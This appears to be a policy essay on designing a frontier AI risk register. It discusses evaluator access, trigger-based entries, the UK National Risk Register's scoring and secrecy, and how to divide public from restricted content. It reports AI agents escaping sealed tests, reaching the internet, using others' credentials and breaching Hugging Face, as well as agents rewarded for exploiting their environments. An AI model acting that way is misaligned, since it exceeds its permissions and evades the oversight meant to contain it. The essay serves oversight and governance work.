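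After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited what outside reviewers examined. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to analyse what had happened, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs in May, in June and on 5 July fall outside that week. To its credit, OpenAI described them in its own report, but readers have only the company's account. Anthropic said it was discussing a broader review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. At the end of August, it was still planning this review.

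An evaluator who worked at the company every day might have seen the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach. But OpenAI's own staff saw that alert and let the test continue, so the evaluator would also have needed the confidence to disagree and someone outside the team to tell.

Evaluators could also watch training, which they can't see if they test only the finished model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. That kind of evidence would greatly improve a register entry on agents that exceed their instructions.

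An independent evaluator isn't necessarily careful. The incidents at Anthropic and Google took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company. Embedded evaluators also wouldn't help a register much if they could report only to the developer. They would need permission to tell the register's author at least that an event specified in advance had occurred, even if the details stayed inside the company.

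### Entries that state triggers

An author could also write trigger-based entries, which state what the author will conclude, or ask others to do, if a particular event occurs. These need less updating than ordinary entries, which describe what current models can do. A trigger-based entry for agents that escape from tests might look like this.

| Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet from a test that should have been sealed | Every developer searches its records for similar cases |
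| An agent uses somebody else's password or credentials outside the test | The author raises the likelihood by one band and warns operators of essential services |
| Two developers report the same behaviour within three months | The author treats it as a problem across the industry |
| Nobody has supplied a new test result for five months | The author marks the capability evidence as out of date |

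OpenAI's investigation shows that its agents had done the first two things by the end of May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A register with these triggers could have prompted a search of every company's records while Anthropic's and Google's incidents were still undiscovered. Someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise the events and report them, but it is easier to recognise that an agent got onto the internet than to decide whether a strange log entry indicates a serious risk.

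The five-month limit in the last row comes from AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can do roughly doubles in that time. An expired entry could still be right, but readers would know not to rely on it.

Triggers also have weaknesses. The register's author has to decide in advance which evidence would matter, and may choose wrongly for a hazard nobody has seen before. A new model might also meet several triggers at once, leaving no time to respond to the earlier ones. If a trigger depends on a test, the author would need to make that test compulsory or run it itself. But a public body could at least apply the same triggers to every developer, whereas developers set their own thresholds.

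The approach suits a government author because the slow work can be done in advance. Officials could spend a year consulting on what should follow from each kind of evidence, and the result would hardly go out of date because it would make no claim about current models. Confirming that a trigger had been met might then take a day.

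## Whether to publish or classify the register

A government body that obtained good information about frontier models would still have to decide who could read it. For national emergencies, the UK government keeps two versions of one assessment, the classified National Security Risk Assessment and the public National Risk Register. It has published the register since 2008, most recently as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026).

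### How Britain's two registers work

For each risk, the responsible UK government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" rather than predicting the most likely one. This is the worst plausible version of the emergency, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious acts such as cyber-attacks, it looks only two years ahead because those threats change faster. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the scales for these estimates.

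| Score | Likelihood | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials score seven kinds of impact, including deaths, cost, and damage to essential services and the environment, and combine the scores into one. They judge how likely an attack is by considering what the attackers want to do, what they are able to do, and how vulnerable their targets are.

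These scales suit rare catastrophes better than the toolkit that British departments use for their own AI projects, because they score a 4% chance higher than a one-in-a-million chance. But the two-year period would be awkward for AI. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 34-fold in two years, so a two-year estimate would largely concern models that nobody has built yet. The register's author would have to state how much progress it had assumed, or choose a shorter period.

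Officials leave some "highly sensitive areas" out of the public version, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They also group the most sensitive of the remaining risks and publish only the average scores, to protect national security or commercial information. In the 2025 edition, for example, cyber-attacks on infrastructure are scored together, with a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact of 3.

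Average impact scores can mislead readers. Suppose a group contains one attack with an impact of 5, which could kill more than 1,000 people, and another with an impact of 1, which would kill eight at most. The average is 3, the score for 41 to 200 deaths, which describes neither attack. Two attacks that each scored 3 would have the same average. A frontier AI register that used this method could hide the catastrophes people most want it to cover, so its author should also publish the highest score in each group.

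### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that it was "barely mentioned" (Tech Monitor, 2023). Jones was a minister by July 2026, when the new edition came out, and he presented the government's annual resilience statement to Parliament. According to Defence Online (2026), that edition has seven new risks, including cyber-attacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems. The official guide still treats AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse, for instance by automating cyber-attacks.

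The UK government's method partly explains this. The register covers "acute" risks, which are events that need an emergency response, and the 2025 edition put AI among the "chronic" risks, which cause harm gradually. It listed AI and gave it a few sentences but no score. The full analysis of chronic risks was classified at the time, but the government published it six months later as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which suggests that much of it had never needed protection.

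The Chronic Risks Analysis has a four-page entry on AI, focused on frontier models. It covers bias, fraud, disinformation, cyber-attacks and job losses, and notes that frontier AI could help someone design a biological weapon. It has no likelihood or impact scores, because officials think such estimates work less well for long-term problems. It does not discuss loss of control, which Jarvis says is in the unpublished AI Risk Register. The government plans a new edition of the analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

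AI doesn't fit neatly into the division between acute and chronic risks. Job losses may be gradual, but an AI agent that shut down a water company's pumps would cause a sudden emergency. Officials have partly dealt with this by requiring the department responsible for each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks affect it whenever the registers are updated. That should work for cyber-attacks and weapons, which already have their own entries, but loss of control over AI doesn't obviously belong under any existing entry.

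### Parliament's complaint about secrecy

A House of Lords committee examined the system during the Covid-19 pandemic and concluded that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily". Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), found that local emergency planners, volunteer groups and businesses all struggled to get the information they needed. The committee also thought that officials sometimes kept things secret because they feared criticism. According to WiredGov, it recommended a presumption of publication, with exceptions only for direct risks to national security.

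In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), a member of the committee recalled the official in charge telling them that other governments regarded the classified assessment as a "gold standard". Yet the government had projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease such as a coronavirus, and by the time of the debate, in January 2023, about 211,000 people had died of COVID-19.

However, the figure of 100 appeared in the public register of 2017, and the government still hadn't corrected it when the pandemic began. Publishing a number is evidently not enough to get it fixed. Outside experts also need the assumptions behind it, and officials have to answer their objections, as Ofcom did after consulting on its register.

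Ministers have since promised more openness, and the government describes the 2026 edition as "transparent by default". But the public version may still be well behind the classified one. Officials can now update the classified assessment whenever they have new evidence, while the last two public editions each came out about a year and a half after the previous one.

### Britain publishes more test results, and America fewer

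The AI Security Institute (AISI) was also secretive at first. In December 2025 it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". The UK government hoped that publication would build trust and counter hype, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI became much more open in 2026, when it began to publish results for named models.

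In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the US testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models for the government. Congress asked about the halt in August, and Associated Press reported in November that the centre still wasn't publishing its safety research.

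The halt has not been total. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, and DualChem came out in October. But neither is an assessment of a major new American model, the kind of assessment a register would need most.

The rules for testing have also been hard to see. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released its voluntary testing framework by 10 September.

### What secrecy would protect

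Some information would directly help attackers, most clearly a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The most dangerous example is probably a corrected laboratory procedure for growing a virus. A test score is much less useful to them. Criminals who read that a model broke into every test network may decide to try that model, but they would probably have heard how capable it was from its developer's announcements.

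Testers also have to keep their test questions private, as AISI does with its biology and chemistry ones, because a high score means very little if a developer has trained the model on the answers.

Officials need to protect intelligence because an attacker who learns what they know may work out how they found out. But officials can often publish a conclusion and withhold its source. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is a public assessment that draws partly on intelligence. It concluded that generative AI would be more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones. Readers could debate that conclusion without knowing which agency had contributed what.

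Developers' commercial secrets are a good reason to delay publication but rarely a reason to prevent it permanently. A company has an interest in hiding an unreleased model from competitors, but that interest mostly disappears once the model is released. Details of how the company trained the model may stay valuable for longer, but a risk register seldom needs them. The EU's confidentiality rules already allow officials to draw general conclusions from protected documents.

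Conditions attached to access are harder to deal with, because a company that lets AISI test a model voluntarily can ask for silence in return. Still, developers seem to tolerate quite a lot of publicity. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published several vulnerabilities that AISI found in their models, but none found by the US centre. The companies choose what they publish, though, and might object to a government publishing the rest. A legal right of access would largely remove this problem. Without one, AISI should at least agree publication terms with the company before a test starts, while neither side knows the result.

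### What publication would add

Outside experts can find mistakes in a register only if they can read it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise supported by NIST, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They used NIST's list of AI risks as their guide and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. NIST needed that criticism to improve the list, and companies using the list could have learned from it too. But NIST never published the study, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

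Smaller organisations would gain the most from a public register. A large bank can hire its own AI testers and may have staff with security clearance, while a regional water company probably has neither. Publication would also help governments without close ties to Britain. Britain might share a classified register with its closest allies, but most governments whose citizens use the same models would never see it.

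The public also has an interest in how officials reach their decisions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety have enormous public consequences and that officials should explain and justify them to the public. A minister who restricts or allows a model on the basis of a secret entry is asking people to trust both the evidence and the minister's reading of it.

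Secret rules are unfair to the companies that have to follow them. Because the US executive order relies on classified benchmarks, a developer may find it hard to work out whether the government's scheme covers its model. This matters less while the scheme is voluntary. If a law required developers to take account of a register, as British law does with Ofcom's risk profiles, they would need to be able to read the parts that applied to them. A fully classified register could inform officials, but the law could not fairly require developers to take account of it.

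### Hazards, capabilities and risk estimates

The case for publishing is strongest for a list of hazards. The United States and China have both published lists that include biological weapons and cyber-attacks, so attackers would learn very little from another one. The main exception is a new hazard that defenders have not had time to prepare for. The body writing the register could hold that entry back for a few weeks while it warned the people who could do something about the hazard.

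Capability statements need more care. The author should normally publish the result and the test conditions, but withhold the test materials and any method that an attacker could copy. The author could wait to publish results for an unreleased model until its release. Models that companies never release need a different rule, because otherwise the register would omit some of the most capable systems. The author could describe such a model's abilities without naming it, although some readers would guess its identity because there are so few developers.

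Risk estimates are the hardest part of the register to decide whether to publish. They depend heavily on judgement, so outside criticism could improve them the most, but they also use the most sensitive evidence, such as which groups are planning attacks and which companies have weak defences. The National Risk Register takes a reasonable middle course by giving likelihood and impact bands for terrorist attacks, including chemical and biological ones, without naming the likely attackers. An AI register could do the same, provided it also published its main assumptions.

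### A cyber-attack entry in two versions

Both versions of a two-tier register would have the same fields. For AI-assisted attacks on essential services, the register's author could divide the information like this.

| Field | Public version | Restricted version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI-assisted intrusion into the systems that run essential services | Nothing |
| Path to harm | The main stages, from first access to loss of service | The equipment that is easiest to reach and the steps that most often stop attackers |
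| Models concerned | Names and versions of released models; the number of unreleased models tested | Names of unreleased and internal models |
| Capability evidence | Success rates, attempts, cost, tools and whether the safeguards were on | Designs of the test networks and full records of the attacks |
| Safeguards | Whether testers got past them, and roughly how long it took | The methods that worked |
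| Exposure | Common weaknesses in company networks; how far open-weight models are behind | Named operators with weak defences; developers' records of attempted misuse |
| Likelihood | A band, with the period and the assumed rate of AI progress | A narrower estimate, with intelligence about particular groups |
| Impact | A band, with examples of lost service, cost and deaths | Likely effects at particular sites |
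| Confidence | A rating and the main disagreements | Disagreements that depend on secret evidence |
| Date | The date of each piece of evidence; the number of items withheld | A date for reviewing each withheld item |

The public version would be useful from the start, because much of its content is already public. AISI has published the success rates, costs and test conditions for its simulated networks. The National Risk Register supplies some of what AISI lacks, including a likelihood band for cyber-attacks on infrastructure of all kinds. Tech Monitor reported that its 2023 edition also described possible consequences, such as a disruption to gas supplies lasting up to three months. The register's author would mainly have to estimate how much AI changes those figures.

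Infrastructure operators need more than the public version. An electricity company should see the restricted information about its own equipment, even if nobody else outside government does. The government body could give it a short private warning, which would be faster than getting its staff cleared to read the whole register.

### Who decides, and when to release the rest

Whoever decides what to withhold should have no stake in hiding bad news. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its alarming 1965 accident estimates from the public, and the NIST study seems to have disappeared for political reasons. In both cases officials could have cited security or caution as grounds for withholding the work, but publishing it would also have embarrassed someone.

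The register's author could start from the Lords committee's presumption of publication. A security agency or developer that wanted to withhold something would have to explain in writing what harm publishing it would do. A reviewer outside the author's department would settle disagreements by a fixed deadline. If the reviewer missed the deadline, most disputed items should be published. Working jailbreaks and biological methods should stay out of the public version until someone decides otherwise, because publishing them can't be undone.

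The software industry already delays disclosure of security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has fixed it or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem. The same approach would work fairly well for a jailbreak, because the developer can block it, though a slightly different version may still get through.

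A fixed period of secrecy works less well for dangerous capabilities than for software bugs. A developer can't patch a model's skill at breaking into networks, and the most useful repairs may be to thousands of other organisations' computers. The fixed period may be too short for the slowest of them, but waiting for all of them would mean never publishing. Open-weight models also catch up within months. After that, anyone can download a comparable model and test it, so there is little point in keeping the old result secret.

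The government body could use both events and deadlines to decide when to publish. It would publish a capability result when the developer released the model, when an open-weight model reached the same level, or after six months, whichever came first. It would publish the outline of a jailbreak once the developer had blocked it and testers had confirmed the fix. Intelligence sources and detailed biological methods would have no automatic release date, but somebody would have to review them every year and record a reason for keeping them secret.

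### Checking that the public version is faithful

A public register could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers by what it leaves out. Marking every omission can reduce this danger. The Chronic Risks Analysis lists end-to-end encryption among its 26 risks but has no entry on it, and a note explains that the analysis is under review. Readers don't learn the government's view, but they know that something is missing. If officials had also deleted the name, readers would not have known to ask about it.

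The public and classified versions should also give the same likelihood and impact bands, even when the evidence for them is secret. If officials could not publish a band, they would have to write "withheld" instead of substituting a lower one.

Someone outside the author's organisation would need to read both versions to confirm this. The Lords committee did something similar in 2021, when the government showed it an Official-Sensitive version of the classified assessment. The members used it to check their own conclusions, published none of its contents and suggested changes to ministers in private. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is another candidate. In 2020 a peer proposed giving that committee confidential material on the government's preparations for emergencies, and the minister replied that the assessment had security implications (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Harris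 of Haringey*, 2020). But in 2026 the government referred more than 300 documents to the committee because it believed that publishing them in response to a parliamentary motion would harm national security (Westminster Brief, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026).

Parliamentarians could confirm that the two versions matched, but few of them could judge whether a test result supported a rating. They would need technical advisers with security clearance who worked for neither the author nor a developer. Such people are scarce, but a committee that met a few times a year would need only a handful. After each review, the committee could publish a short statement of how many entries it had compared and how many it thought were misleading in the public version.

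Readers, especially those in other countries, may not trust a British committee. For them, the author could publish a digital fingerprint of each restricted field on the day it wrote the field. This is a code that anyone can calculate from a text and that changes completely if a single word changes. When the author later released the field, readers could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had rewritten the text in hindsight. The author would have to add random characters to short fields before calculating the code, because otherwise a reader could guess "likelihood 4" and test the guess against the code.
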